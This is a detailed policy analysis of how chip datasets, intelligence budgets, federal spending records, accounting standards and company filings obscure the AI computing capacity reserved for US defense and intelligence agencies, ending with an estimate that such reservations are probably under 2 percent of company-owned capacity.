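1. It estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia has sold, mostly from the company's revenue and average chip prices. Nvidia often delivers to a company that assembles servers, so the GPU may enter the total weeks or months before Amazon switches it on.
2. It divides the total among the buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI takes the individual shares from analysts and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements. It puts Amazon at about 8 percent of that revenue in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025.
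3. It converts revenue into chips. The largest buyers pay an estimated 5 to 10 percent less than others, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.
4. It adds the Trainium and Inferentia chips that Amazon designs for itself. Epoch AI credits all of these to Amazon because it knows of no sales to outside customers.

A GPU in Secret-East counts toward Amazon's total, along with the chips that Anthropic rents and those that Amazon uses for its retail business. Epoch AI breaks the data down by time period, manufacturer, owner and chip type, and a GPU in a Secret region can match one in the public cloud in all four categories. The data does not include location, so an analyst cannot separate the chips at a particular site from the rest.

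Epoch AI does not appear to have a separate rule for government customers, so it presumably counts chips that the CIA rents from Amazon as Amazon's, just as it counts other rented chips as their owner's.

Epoch AI also defines ownership informally. For example, it lists Colossus 2 under xAI, although outside investors own part of the site. This makes little difference for JWCC, because its terms already leave Amazon as the owner of the hardware.

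### What the uncertainty ranges cover

Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible values for sales and market shares, then reports the median and the 5th-to-95th percentile range. For the Nvidia chips that Google owned at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of 955,000 to 1.59 million H100-equivalents. The width of that range is about 28 times the capacity of the hypothetical cluster, so Google could have several such clusters in sealed regions without visibly affecting the estimate.

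CoreWeave publishes much more about its hardware, so its range is far narrower, at 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. But both ranges reflect uncertainty about how many chips a company has. Even an exact count would not show how many chips CoreWeave had reserved for an agency.

### The five companies' 71 percent

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, so the five companies' share would be over 10 million.

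All five companies except Meta are JWCC suppliers, so the 71 percent includes the AI chips they own in classified regions. The figure is good evidence of how concentrated ownership is, but weaker evidence of how much computing the companies can use as they like, because it also includes capacity they have rented out or reserved.

The five companies' share can rise or fall depending on how a government obtains its chips, even when the government gets the same amount of computing. Suppose the world has 15 million H100-equivalents and the Pentagon wants another million. If the Pentagon buys them for its AI Arsenal, the five companies' share falls to about 67 percent. If Amazon buys them and reserves them for the Pentagon, the share rises to about 73 percent.

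### Government-owned chips in "Other"

Chip Owners has no category for governments. Epoch AI puts owners it does not list separately into "Other" and says it has no complete breakdown of them. The largest group in "Other" is probably smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. The category also includes businesses that buy their own chips and research organizations such as the US national laboratories.

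Epoch AI assigns all 2024 and 2025 sales of AMD's MI300A, a chip mainly for scientific computing, to "Other". El Capitan, the nuclear weapons supercomputer, uses this chip, so its hardware is in the same category as that of the carmaker Tesla, which has about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's data cannot show how much AI hardware governments own, let alone how much company hardware they have reserved. The "Other" category combines owners that Epoch AI does not estimate individually, which together hold roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing capacity. Treating that category as the public sector would overstate government ownership many times over.

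The term "sovereign AI" can also mislead. Nvidia uses it for projects backed by governments outside the United States, and these projects brought in about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. Companies seem to own most of the hardware in them. Nvidia's definition does not cover the Pentagon's "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" request.

A method based on sales can miss some chips. Epoch AI notes that any chips Nvidia kept and used itself would not be in its sales data. Similarly, if AMD kept ownership of some of the GPUs in the Lux machine as its part of the investment, those may never appear as sales. Any GPUs it sold to the Energy Department belong in the count.

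### Chip Users and its five developers

Epoch AI introduced Chip Users in September 2026 to estimate how much computing capacity the leading AI developers have for research, training and running their models. These were its estimates for the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI:

| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
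| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or at most 41 percent of the world total. Epoch AI has argued that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to work on the most advanced models. Government use is part of the remainder, along with advertising systems, Chinese companies and thousands of smaller users. The data lists no governments, but this is not evidence that they use little capacity.

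Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the project focuses on organizations at the cutting edge because their computing capacity helps explain AI progress. The project began with large American developers, partly because its researchers know that industry best. An intelligence agency that runs other people's models would not qualify, however many chips it had.

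Epoch AI's definition of use would suit reserved capacity well because it includes all the chips available to a developer, even idle ones.

Evidence for estimating an intelligence agency's chips would be hard to find. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converted the power the company disclosed for the end of 2025 into chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling. It checked the result against an estimate based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion, which gave a similar total of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. No comparable figure for power or spending on AI chips is public for a US intelligence agency.

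### Government work recorded under a developer

Chip Users may still include some government use, listed under the company whose model the agency runs. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind includes the computing that runs Gemini for Google Cloud's business customers. The computing that answers questions Pentagon staff ask Gemini through GenAI.mil would therefore count, at least in principle, as Google DeepMind's use.

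Chips are harder to assign to an AI developer when a cloud company hosts the developer's models. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on its cloud partners' services and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, so Epoch AI generally leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that this choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

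If the companies use the same billing arrangements in their classified regions, the datasets could count identical work by two agencies differently. One agency's use of Claude on Amazon's hardware would add to Anthropic's total, but another's use of GPT-4 on Microsoft's hardware would not add to any company's total.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a developer may lack "operational control" over hosted capacity and be unable to move it to research. This is almost certainly true in a classified region, where the developer may not see the prompts.

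### Public, private and mixed systems

Pilz and colleagues come closest to measuring the balance between governments and companies. They looked for AI supercomputers in company announcements, news reports, research papers and existing lists. A system qualified if it was on a single campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. They then classified each one by its owner:

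| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Private | A company owns it |
| Public | A government body or a university owns it |
| Public/Private | Both sectors own it, or a government supplied more than 25 percent of the funding for a private project |

Companies' share of the computing performance in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent by early 2025, while public bodies' share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Higher spending by companies explains much of the change. The hardware in xAI's first Colossus data center was worth about $7 billion, while El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each.

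The 15 percent figure overstates the share that governments own because "public" includes universities. It overstates the share that defense agencies own by much more, since many government machines, including Frontier, are for civilian science.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it covers government systems much better than company systems, because governments publish more about their machines. This difference could make the public share look too high. If the dataset included half of public capacity but only a tenth of the rest, the true public share would be less than 4 percent.

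Better coverage of companies in the datasets would raise their share of computing owned, but counting reserved chips under the agencies with exclusive use of them would lower companies' share of computing available to use. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies may have access to private systems through the cloud, but do not estimate how much.

The shares also date from March 2025, when the operational systems in the dataset had roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total. By September 2026, SpaceX's two Colossus data centers alone had about 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI, which publishes the dataset. Epoch AI now marks the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to its newer AI Data Centers database, which covers individual sites and their users.

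### Rent, funding and the 25 percent rule

The dataset has a field for users, but that field does not determine whether a system is classed as public or private. Epoch AI's record for the planned expansion of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, lists Oracle as the owner and Microsoft and OpenAI among the users, and classes the site as private. If an agency had exclusive use of a similar site, the record could name the US government as the user and would still class the site as private.

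The records are also incomplete. Epoch AI has filled in the users for 59 percent of them, often with just the owner's name. It defines the owner as whoever owns the computing hardware, who may be different from the building's owner or a customer with a long lease.

The 25 percent rule could put some reserved systems in the mixed class, depending on how the government paid. If an agency gave a company $200 million toward the $660 million cost of the hypothetical cluster, it would supply 30 percent of the funding and the cluster would be Public/Private. If it paid the same $200 million in rent over five years, the cluster would probably be private, even though the agency might have exclusive use in both cases.

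Lux could belong in any of the three classes because neither the Energy Department nor AMD has published who owns it or how much of the cost the government paid. It is public if the department owns all of it and mixed if AMD owns part. If AMD owns all of it, the class depends on whether the government paid more than a quarter of the cost.

### Misclassified chips and missing chips

A dataset can distort a count of government computing by listing reserved chips under a label that readers take to mean commercial use, or by leaving them out.

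Chip Owners counts most reserved chips without identifying them as reserved. Epoch AI allocates every chip it thinks Nvidia has sold, so the total already includes chips in unreported secret clusters. An analyst who learned that Amazon had 50,000 GPUs in its classified regions should mark them as reserved within Amazon's total, because adding them to the world total would count them twice.

Most reserved chips are probably missing from the data compiled by Pilz and colleagues. The dataset includes only systems with some kind of public record, and the researchers found few such records even for ordinary clouds. They estimate that they covered 43 percent of Meta's chips but less than 5 percent of Google's. For Amazon, they give 10 percent in one place and zero in another. Classified regions are presumably even harder to find.

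The dataset's rules would exclude some reserved systems even if their details were public. In March 2025, a system needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents to qualify, while Maven's daily text processing would take 1,600 H100s even at the highest estimate. A region spread over several sites would not count as one system, and the published shares leave out planned systems such as Amazon's 100,000 government GPUs.

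Correcting the labels could still matter because the dataset is small. A cluster of 23,000 H100-equivalents would be about 2 percent of the dataset's total, so relabeling one from private to public would change the split from about 80 percent private and 15 percent public to about 78 and 17.

Pilz and colleagues worry that governments know too little about companies' computing capacity, and suggest requiring companies to report it. But a government that has signed a contract for reserved chips can find out what it has, while outside researchers lack that information.

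All of this is consistent with the datasets' stated task. Epoch AI says that Chip Owners "tracks ownership, not usage", and Pilz and colleagues define their classes by owner. But Epoch AI also describes its goal as showing "which companies control the world's AI compute". Ownership is a reasonable proxy for control of most chips, but a poor one for chips in a sealed government region.

The table shows how each main arrangement would probably appear. "Absent" means that Chip Users has no entry for the government's use.

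| Arrangement | What the government can use | Chip Owners | Chip Users | AI supercomputer dataset, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions | All of it, shared with approved contractors | Amazon | Absent, or under the model's developer | Private |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | The chips answering its requests | Google | Google DeepMind | Private |
| CoreWeave cluster reserved for one agency | All of it | CoreWeave | Absent | Private |
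| AI Arsenal chips that the Pentagon buys | All of it | Other | Absent | Public |
| Commercial data center on an Army base | The portion set aside in the lease | Whoever owns the chips | The tenant, if it is one of the five developers | Private |
| Lux | Half the computing time | Other, or missing if AMD kept the chips | Absent | Any of the three classes |
| El Capitan | All of it | Other | Absent | Public |
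| Colossus 2 | No published right to use any | xAI | SpaceXAI, and Anthropic for the part it rents | Private |
| Australia's Top Secret cloud | All of it, for Australian agencies | Presumably Amazon | Absent | Presumably private |

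## What budgets, spending records and company accounts leave out

Chip datasets cannot separate an agency's reserved chips from the rest of Amazon's, so an analyst might trace spending instead. Federal agencies publish budgets and most of their contracts, and listed companies publish audited accounts. But secrecy rules keep many classified purchases out of the government's published records. The main obstacle in company accounts is ordinary accounting, which combines government orders with much larger commercial sales.

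### The intelligence budget total

The US government publishes two main figures for intelligence spending. The National Intelligence Program pays for agencies such as the CIA, and the government requested $81.9 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations, and the government requested $50.0 billion for it for the same year, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

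Since 2007, a law based on a 9/11 Commission recommendation has required the director of national intelligence to publish the amount Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days after each fiscal year ends. The amount requested for the program was first published in February 2011, according to ODNI's *IC Budget*. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025).

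Except for unclassified appropriations, the breakdown of the intelligence budget totals is secret, with no public figures for the CIA, cloud computing or AI chips. The totals also don't show shifts in spending within them. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) shows that the fiscal 2026 request was also $81.9 billion, but moving a billion dollars from satellites to computing would leave the total the same.

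### Contracts that stay out of the spending database

The U.S. Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 created USAspending.gov, a public website that lists who receives federal money, how much and for what. The law does not require agencies to disclose anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, including classified information and some unclassified information, such as trade secrets. The site also omits classified budget documents.

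USAspending takes its contract data from the Federal Procurement Data System, where contracting officers record their purchases. *Reporting Data* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, excludes a contract if the required data would itself be classified, or if another authority keeps it out of the system, for example because reporting it "would compromise national security". The Defense Department's guidance, DFARS PGI's *Contract Reporting*, also excludes contracts and orders "that are themselves classified".

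An order for classified work can itself be unclassified. If the Army buys computing in a Secret cloud and the order's price, supplier and description are unclassified, the contracting officer reports it like any other order. If the order's existence is secret, the spending database has no entry for it, not even a redacted one.

Several agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, also withheld data on unclassified contracts from the USAspending website when it was new. They argued that putting the data online could create a security weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*. The federation pointed out that some of this information had been public before the website existed.

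The public cannot see the Defense Department's reported contracts until 90 days after the contracting officer signs them, a delay meant to reduce risk to military operations. For most other agencies the wait is about five days, according to *About the Data* (2025), USAspending's guide to its own records. A Defense Department order signed on September 30, the last day of the fiscal year, would become public in late December. The delay is one more reason the JWCC obligations GovTribe counted by September 2026 were lower than the department's own total for orders.

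### Deals that are not "contracts"

Some unclassified deals fall outside the reporting rule because of how it defines a contract. The definition in FAR's *Subpart 4.6* covers purchases and rentals that use "appropriated dollars" but excludes real property leases and "other transactions". Other transactions are legally binding agreements that do not have to follow the usual purchasing rules, so agencies often use them for prototypes, as the Pentagon did in its 2025 deal with OpenAI.

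The definition would also leave out any computing that a data center on Army land provides to the Army as rent. The Army wouldn't be spending appropriated money, so it would have no purchase to report, even if the computing were unclassified.

Spending records can also omit subcontractors. If Leidos won an unclassified contract and paid CoreWeave to supply the chips, Leidos would normally have to report that payment. But FAR's *Reporting Executive Compensation and First-Tier Subcontract Awards* does not require companies to disclose classified information, so CoreWeave could be missing from the records of a classified deal. Unclassified records can also overstate subcontract spending. Until the reporting system changed in March 2025, suppliers often reported the same subcontract several times, and some subcontract totals exceeded the value of the main contract.

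Spending records contain some errors that are unrelated to secrecy. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that parts of the department's spending data for the last quarter of fiscal 2020 were inaccurate, incomplete or late. A contract's absence from the data is therefore weak evidence that an agency is hiding it.

### Federal accounting standard SFFAS 56

Agencies also publish annual financial statements, much as companies do. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) sets the rules for them. In 2016 the Defense Department was preparing for its first full audit, and it told the board that some of the normal rules would force it to reveal classified information. The board responded with FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018), or SFFAS 56, which permits three kinds of change to a public statement:

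- An agency may move an amount from one line to another without explaining the move, or omit a required disclosure. The change must not alter the agency's net position (what it owns minus what it owes) or the net result of its operations for the year.
- An agency may leave an organization out of its accounts if another part of the government includes it. This can change the net figures of both.
- The board may issue interpretations that allow other changes, including changes to the net figures. The interpretations can themselves be classified.

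Under the first rule, an agency could report $200 million of cloud computing under an unrelated program, as long as its overall cost stayed the same, but it could not use that rule to omit the $200 million entirely. The limits of the third rule are harder to judge because the interpretation that sets them may not be public.

Every federal agency that publishes accounts must state that the standards allow changes to protect classified information, but none may disclose whether it has made any. Some of the 17 organizations and individuals who commented on the draft wanted agencies to disclose when they had made changes. The board decided that this would reveal classified information, since readers could see which agencies had something to hide and in which years. FAS objected in *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs* that agencies could now shift accounts around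 in a potentially misleading way.

SFFAS 56 applies only to federal bodies, so Amazon and Microsoft cannot use it. It also covers only public financial statements, so the classified versions, which cleared officials and members of Congress can read, must still follow the normal accounting rules.

### What companies combine

US accounting rules require a listed company to divide its results into segments that match how its managers run the business. Amazon has three: North America, International and AWS. The AWS segment combines the CIA's payments with those of all other AWS customers. Microsoft and Google likewise report their government cloud revenue within larger cloud segments.

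A company must also disclose any customer that brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as a single customer. Amazon's revenue in 2024 was $638 billion, so US agencies would have had to spend almost $64 billion with it that year to reach the threshold. CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was about $5 billion, so a customer spending about $500 million would have reached it. Even then, the company could have withheld the customer's name. Leidos gets most of its revenue from the government and reports that share, but the figure covers everything from health services to weapons research.

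A company's backlog is the value of work that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet delivered. Accounts usually list it as "remaining performance obligations". Amazon's backlog was $177 billion at the end of 2024, mostly for AWS, and the company does not split the figure between government and commercial customers.

Much government cloud work may never enter the backlog. Contract ceilings do not count toward it, and companies can leave out contracts of a year or less and many that they bill by use, the normal method under JWCC. If an agency can cancel an order without a penalty, the order may count only for the period to which the agency is committed. A five-year reservation with fixed payments is more likely to count in full.

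### What the securities rules permit

Two narrow securities rules deal directly with classified information. SEC Rule 0-6 forbids a company to put classified information in anything it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* requires the company to show the material to the agency concerned before omitting it. In place of the omitted material, the company files a written statement from the agency that the information is classified or that officials are still deciding whether it is. A parallel rule with the same title, eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, applies to documents for selling new shares and bonds.

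Rule 0-6 lets a company omit information but not substitute a false number, and investors could even tell from the agency's statement that something is missing. Amazon would rarely need the rule for a cloud order, because accounting rules don't require it to list an order that small. CoreWeave might need it if a secret customer passed the 10 percent threshold.

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act concerns a company's internal books. The preceding paragraph, 13(b)(2), requires listed companies to keep reasonably detailed and accurate records and a system of financial controls. Under the text in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*, someone cooperating with an agency on national security is free of those duties only if:

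1. The head of the agency has issued a specific written directive, using authority from the president.
2. The directive sets out the facts that it covers.
3. The directive is less than a year old, or the agency head has renewed it in writing.

A directive might, for example, let a company leave a secret customer's name out of its ledger. The exemption applies only to the duties in 13(b)(2), so the company must still file annual and quarterly reports, and 13(b)(5) still forbids anyone to knowingly falsify its books. It is unclear from the text how that ban would apply to, for example, a cover name in a ledger. But neither 13(b)(3) nor Rule 0-6 authorizes a company to misstate its total revenue or assets to investors. No public list of directives exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether a cloud company has ever received one.

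### Following a $1 billion order

Suppose an intelligence agency places a classified order that commits it to paying Amazon $1 billion for five years' exclusive use of the hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster. The price is $200 million a year, or about $2.28 per chip-hour. The comparisons below use Amazon's 2024 accounts, whose totals have since grown.

| Record | What the order adds | What an outsider sees |
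|---|---|---|
| Intelligence budget | $200 million a year | One total of $81.9 billion |
| Spending database | Nothing | Nothing |
| Agency's financial statement, if it publishes one | $200 million a year in costs, perhaps on another line | Combined costs and a standard notice about possible changes |
| Amazon's capital spending | About $660 million to build and equip the cluster | A total of about $83 billion |
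| Amazon's backlog | $1 billion at signing, less each year | A total of $177 billion |
| Amazon's revenue | $200 million a year | An AWS total of $108 billion |

The order is included in nearly all of these totals but is too small to notice in any of them. It adds about a quarter of a percent to the intelligence budget and less than 0.2 percent to AWS's revenue. It is most visible in capital spending, at 0.8 percent of one year's total, but Amazon's spending on commercial data centers changes by far more than that from year to year.

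Adding the rows together would count the same computing twice. Amazon spends $660 million on the cluster, and the agency pays $1 billion to use it. The difference covers electricity, staff and profit. The two amounts also fall in different years because Amazon buys most of the hardware before the agency starts paying, so a jump in revenue cannot be matched to a jump in construction in the same quarter.

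An unclassified order from the Defense Department would be easier to trace. About 90 days after signing, USAspending would show Amazon's name, the money obligated so far and a short description. But *About the Data* warns that some descriptions consist of codes or contain no meaningful information, so identifying the order as AI computing could be as hard as it is for the rest of JWCC spending.

### Clues outside the accounts

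A cluster that draws 21 to 24 megawatts leaves physical traces. Most can show that a data center exists, but few can identify its users.

| Clue | Existence and size | User |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good evidence for a large site | Almost none |
| Power connection | Good evidence of megawatts, if the utility or its regulator publishes them | Usually names only the company that pays for the electricity |
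| Building and generator permits | Floor area, number of generators | Usually names the owner or builder |
| Land records | The plot, but not what is in the building | Useful only if an agency is the buyer, seller, landlord or tenant |
| Job advertisements | A town or region at best | The required clearance can suggest the type of agency |

Power and permit records are the best of these for measuring a site, but they cover the whole building. If a classified room takes up a tenth of a commercial data center, the utility's figure includes the other nine tenths. Data center companies often buy land and apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and work on a military base may not go through the local permit office.

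Job advertisements come closest to identifying a user. A cloud company seeking technicians with Top Secret clearances and polygraph tests is probably staffing a classified region, and the polygraph requirement suggests an agency such as the CIA or the NSA. But the job could be at any of the company's buildings within commuting distance. An advertisement is also a poor guide to capacity, since the hypothetical cluster's roughly 140 racks would need only a small team.

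An analyst could make a reasonable case that a site is classified by combining a new 24-megawatt building, a cloud company's name on the generator permit and a series of advertisements for technicians with security clearances nearby. The analyst would still be guessing who used the site, and any estimate of how many of its chips were for AI would be even less reliable.

The NAACP could count the turbines in Southaven and add up their power, but those figures also left out how heavily the Pentagon relied on Grok. The public learned that from a government court filing.

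### The case for secrecy, and who can still check

A list of classified data centers would help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or missiles. Detailed spending figures could help a foreign intelligence service even without addresses. If one agency's computing bill tripled in a year, a rival could infer that the agency had a new program and start looking for it. FASAB also argues that without SFFAS 56, some agencies might have had to classify their entire financial statements, leaving the public with less information than it has now.

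These arguments for secrecy are stronger for details than for totals. The Defense Department concluded that publishing the $50 billion military intelligence request "does not jeopardize any classified activities". A single annual figure for reserved computing, covering all agencies and sites, would not reveal locations. But it would reveal more than a budget total, because a chip count is a fairly direct measure of what an adversary's AI could do, while $50 billion could be spent on many different things.

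Congress and auditors receive some of the information withheld from the public. The congressional intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees receive classified budget details. An agency head who issues directives under section 13(b)(3) must keep a file of them and send a summary to both intelligence committees every October 1. Under SFFAS 56, agencies must tell auditors with the right clearances what they have changed, and FASAB expects them to keep records that support the changes. The board had proposed formally requiring those records but dropped the idea, partly because its other standards were not that detailed.

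Auditors can check only what an agency has recorded, and the Defense Department failed all eight of its full audits through fiscal 2025. The committees can ask how much computing an agency has reserved, but none of these disclosure rules requires it to report a number of chips.

Congress is considering a change that would at least show how much spending is missing. The *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed on June 10, 2026, would require the Treasury to publish the total value of awards absent from USAspending each year, with the reasons, including whether the spending was classified. It would also bring other transactions into the database within three years. The House has passed its own version. *Goodlander Backed Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Corruption and Expose Billions*, a statement from Representative Maggie Goodlander's office, cites a finding by Congress's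 audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that $77.5 billion of Pentagon spending from fiscal 2021 to 2025 was missing from the site. Her office attributes part of the gap to other transactions. Neither version of the bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

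## Estimating the reserved share

US defense and intelligence agencies probably have exclusive use of less than 2 percent of the AI computing capacity that companies own. Neither the agencies nor the companies have published a figure, so this limit comes from the reported value of the agencies' cloud contracts. The true share could be far smaller.

The limit covers capacity running in December 2026. Amazon's planned government data centers and the Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal would be large additions, but neither is known to supply any computing capacity yet.

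### The state-directed share

A simple formula adds the chips that governments have reserved to those that public bodies own:

State-directed share = P + rC

The state-directed share of all capacity can be estimated as P + rC, where P is the share that public bodies own, C is the share that companies own, and r is the fraction of company capacity reserved for government. In the 2025 data from Pilz and colleagues, P was about 15 percent and C about 80 percent, with the rest in mixed ownership. If governments had reserved 5 percent of company capacity, the state-directed share would have been 15 + (0.05 × 80), or about 19 percent. If they had reserved 10 percent, it would have been about 23 percent.

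Nobody has published a measurement of r, so these results only illustrate what round values of 5 and 10 percent would imply. P also includes universities, which governments may fund but do not usually direct. If universities owned a third of the public capacity, excluding them would lower the 19 percent to 14.

Uneven coverage could distort P even more. If the dataset covered half of public capacity and a tenth of everything else, the true P would be about 3 percent and the true C about 91 percent.

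| | r = 0 | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and C as in the 2025 dataset | 15.0% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| P and C corrected for that coverage | 3.4% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 12.5% |

P has probably fallen since the data ended in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public systems. If all capacity grew at those rates, P would have dropped from 15 percent to about 9 percent by December 2026.

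The estimate for C is more certain because Epoch AI attributes 71 percent to the five largest owners, and other companies own most of the rest.

### Buying chips that the government already rents

Suppose r is 5 percent, so governments have reserved company chips equal to 4 percent of the world's capacity. They then buy all those chips and leave them where they are, running the same work for the same agencies. The recorded public share, P, grows by more than a quarter, from 15 to 19 percent, while C falls from 80 to 76 percent and r falls to zero. The state-directed share is 19 percent both before and after the purchase.

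The AI Arsenal could cause a jump of this kind if agencies gave up rented chips as they moved to government-owned ones. If they kept both, the government would really have more computing capacity. Ownership data alone could not distinguish the two cases.

Renting could also have hidden some of the government's computing in the past. The public share fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to 15 percent in 2025. For reserved chips to explain the whole fall, governments would have needed exclusive use of more than half of all company capacity by 2025. Nothing in the contracts or budgets suggests reservations on that scale, so most of the decline must be real.

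### What is running and what is only planned

Only capacity that is already operating belongs in today's r. The table lists the main US inputs.

| Input | Status in December 2026 | Known size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | Operating | Unpublished | Main part of r |
| Maven's text processing on the top-secret network | Operating | At most about 1,600 H100s | Guide to the low end of r |
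| Lux | Operating | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Left out; civilian and shared |
| Equinox | Under construction by one account, in planning by another | About 23,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents | Left out; civilian and shared |
| Solstice | Announced | 230,000 H100-equivalents or more | Left out; civilian and shared |
| Amazon's government expansion | Announced | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Left out until it operates |
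| Amazon and Nvidia's government GPUs | Announced | 100,000 GPUs | Left out until they operate |
| CoreWeave and Leidos's classified cloud | Announced | Unpublished | Left out until it operates |
| AI Arsenal | Requested | $29.5 billion | Would count in P |
| Contractor-owned part of the Pentagon's $46 billion request | Requested | Unpublished | Would count in r |

Adding up the rows would count some hardware twice. The 100,000 GPUs may be part of Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts, and Maven presumably runs on chips in one of the classified regions. Amazon's $50 billion, its 1.3 gigawatts and the chips it would install are also three measures of the same plan.

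### From dollars to gigawatts

Amazon's plan costs about $38 billion per gigawatt ($50 billion ÷ 1.3), the same as Epoch AI's price for IT power. Epoch AI's price includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and power connections. A gigawatt of facility power costs less, about $30 billion, because some of the power is used for cooling and other overheads instead of computers.

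The match is weak evidence that Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts refers to IT power. If it refers to facility power, the plan should cost about $39 billion, though the security requirements of classified buildings might explain the other $11 billion.

Published estimates of the cost per gigawatt of data center capacity vary, partly because they cover different generations of chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the investment firm Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn for Nvidia's newer chips.

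| Price estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What $29.5 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, facility power | $30 billion | 1.0 GW |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 0.8 GW |
| Epoch AI, IT power | $38 billion | 0.8 GW |
| Foxconn, for Vera Rubin chips | Up to $47 billion | 0.6 GW or more |
| Nvidia | $50 to $60 billion | 0.5 to 0.6 GW |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, a measure that leaves out some of the other computing equipment. That converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to Epoch AI's later figure of $38 billion.

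DefenseScoop reported that the AI Arsenal request covers both secure buildings and the chips inside them, so the full price is the right one to use. The higher prices lower the estimate to as little as 0.5 gigawatts, but they may apply to future chips that do more computing per watt.

### From gigawatts to chips

Existing fleets show how much computing a gigawatt supports. OpenAI's fleet had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate. Colossus 2, which has newer chips, has about 1.2 million per gigawatt (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 0.95 gigawatts of IT power).

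At those rates, the AI Arsenal's 0.5 to 0.8 gigawatts would power roughly 500,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little less than the one million estimated from the hypothetical cluster, whose chips do more computing per watt.

Using Bernstein's price per rack instead of gigawatts gives a similar estimate. Bernstein estimated that an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs costs $5.9 million, including its share of the building. At that price, the $29.5 billion would buy 5,000 racks with 360,000 GPUs, equivalent to 830,000 to 900,000 H100s.

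### Amazon's 100,000 GPUs and 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon's two announcements differ greatly in size. xAI's first Colossus data center needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip counting the whole facility. The hypothetical cluster needs 2.1 to 2.4 kilowatts per chip because its chips use more power. At 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 GPUs would need 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts, or 12 to 19 percent of Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts.

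Newer GPUs may draw more power, but that cannot explain the gap. Each one would have to account for 13 kilowatts to use all 1.3 gigawatts. Several other explanations are possible:

- The larger plan also covers Trainium chips and high-performance computing, according to Amazon.
- Much of the power could go to GovCloud, while Amazon plans the 100,000 GPUs only for classified work.
- The GPUs could be just the first purchase under the larger plan, or a separate project that uses none of its power.

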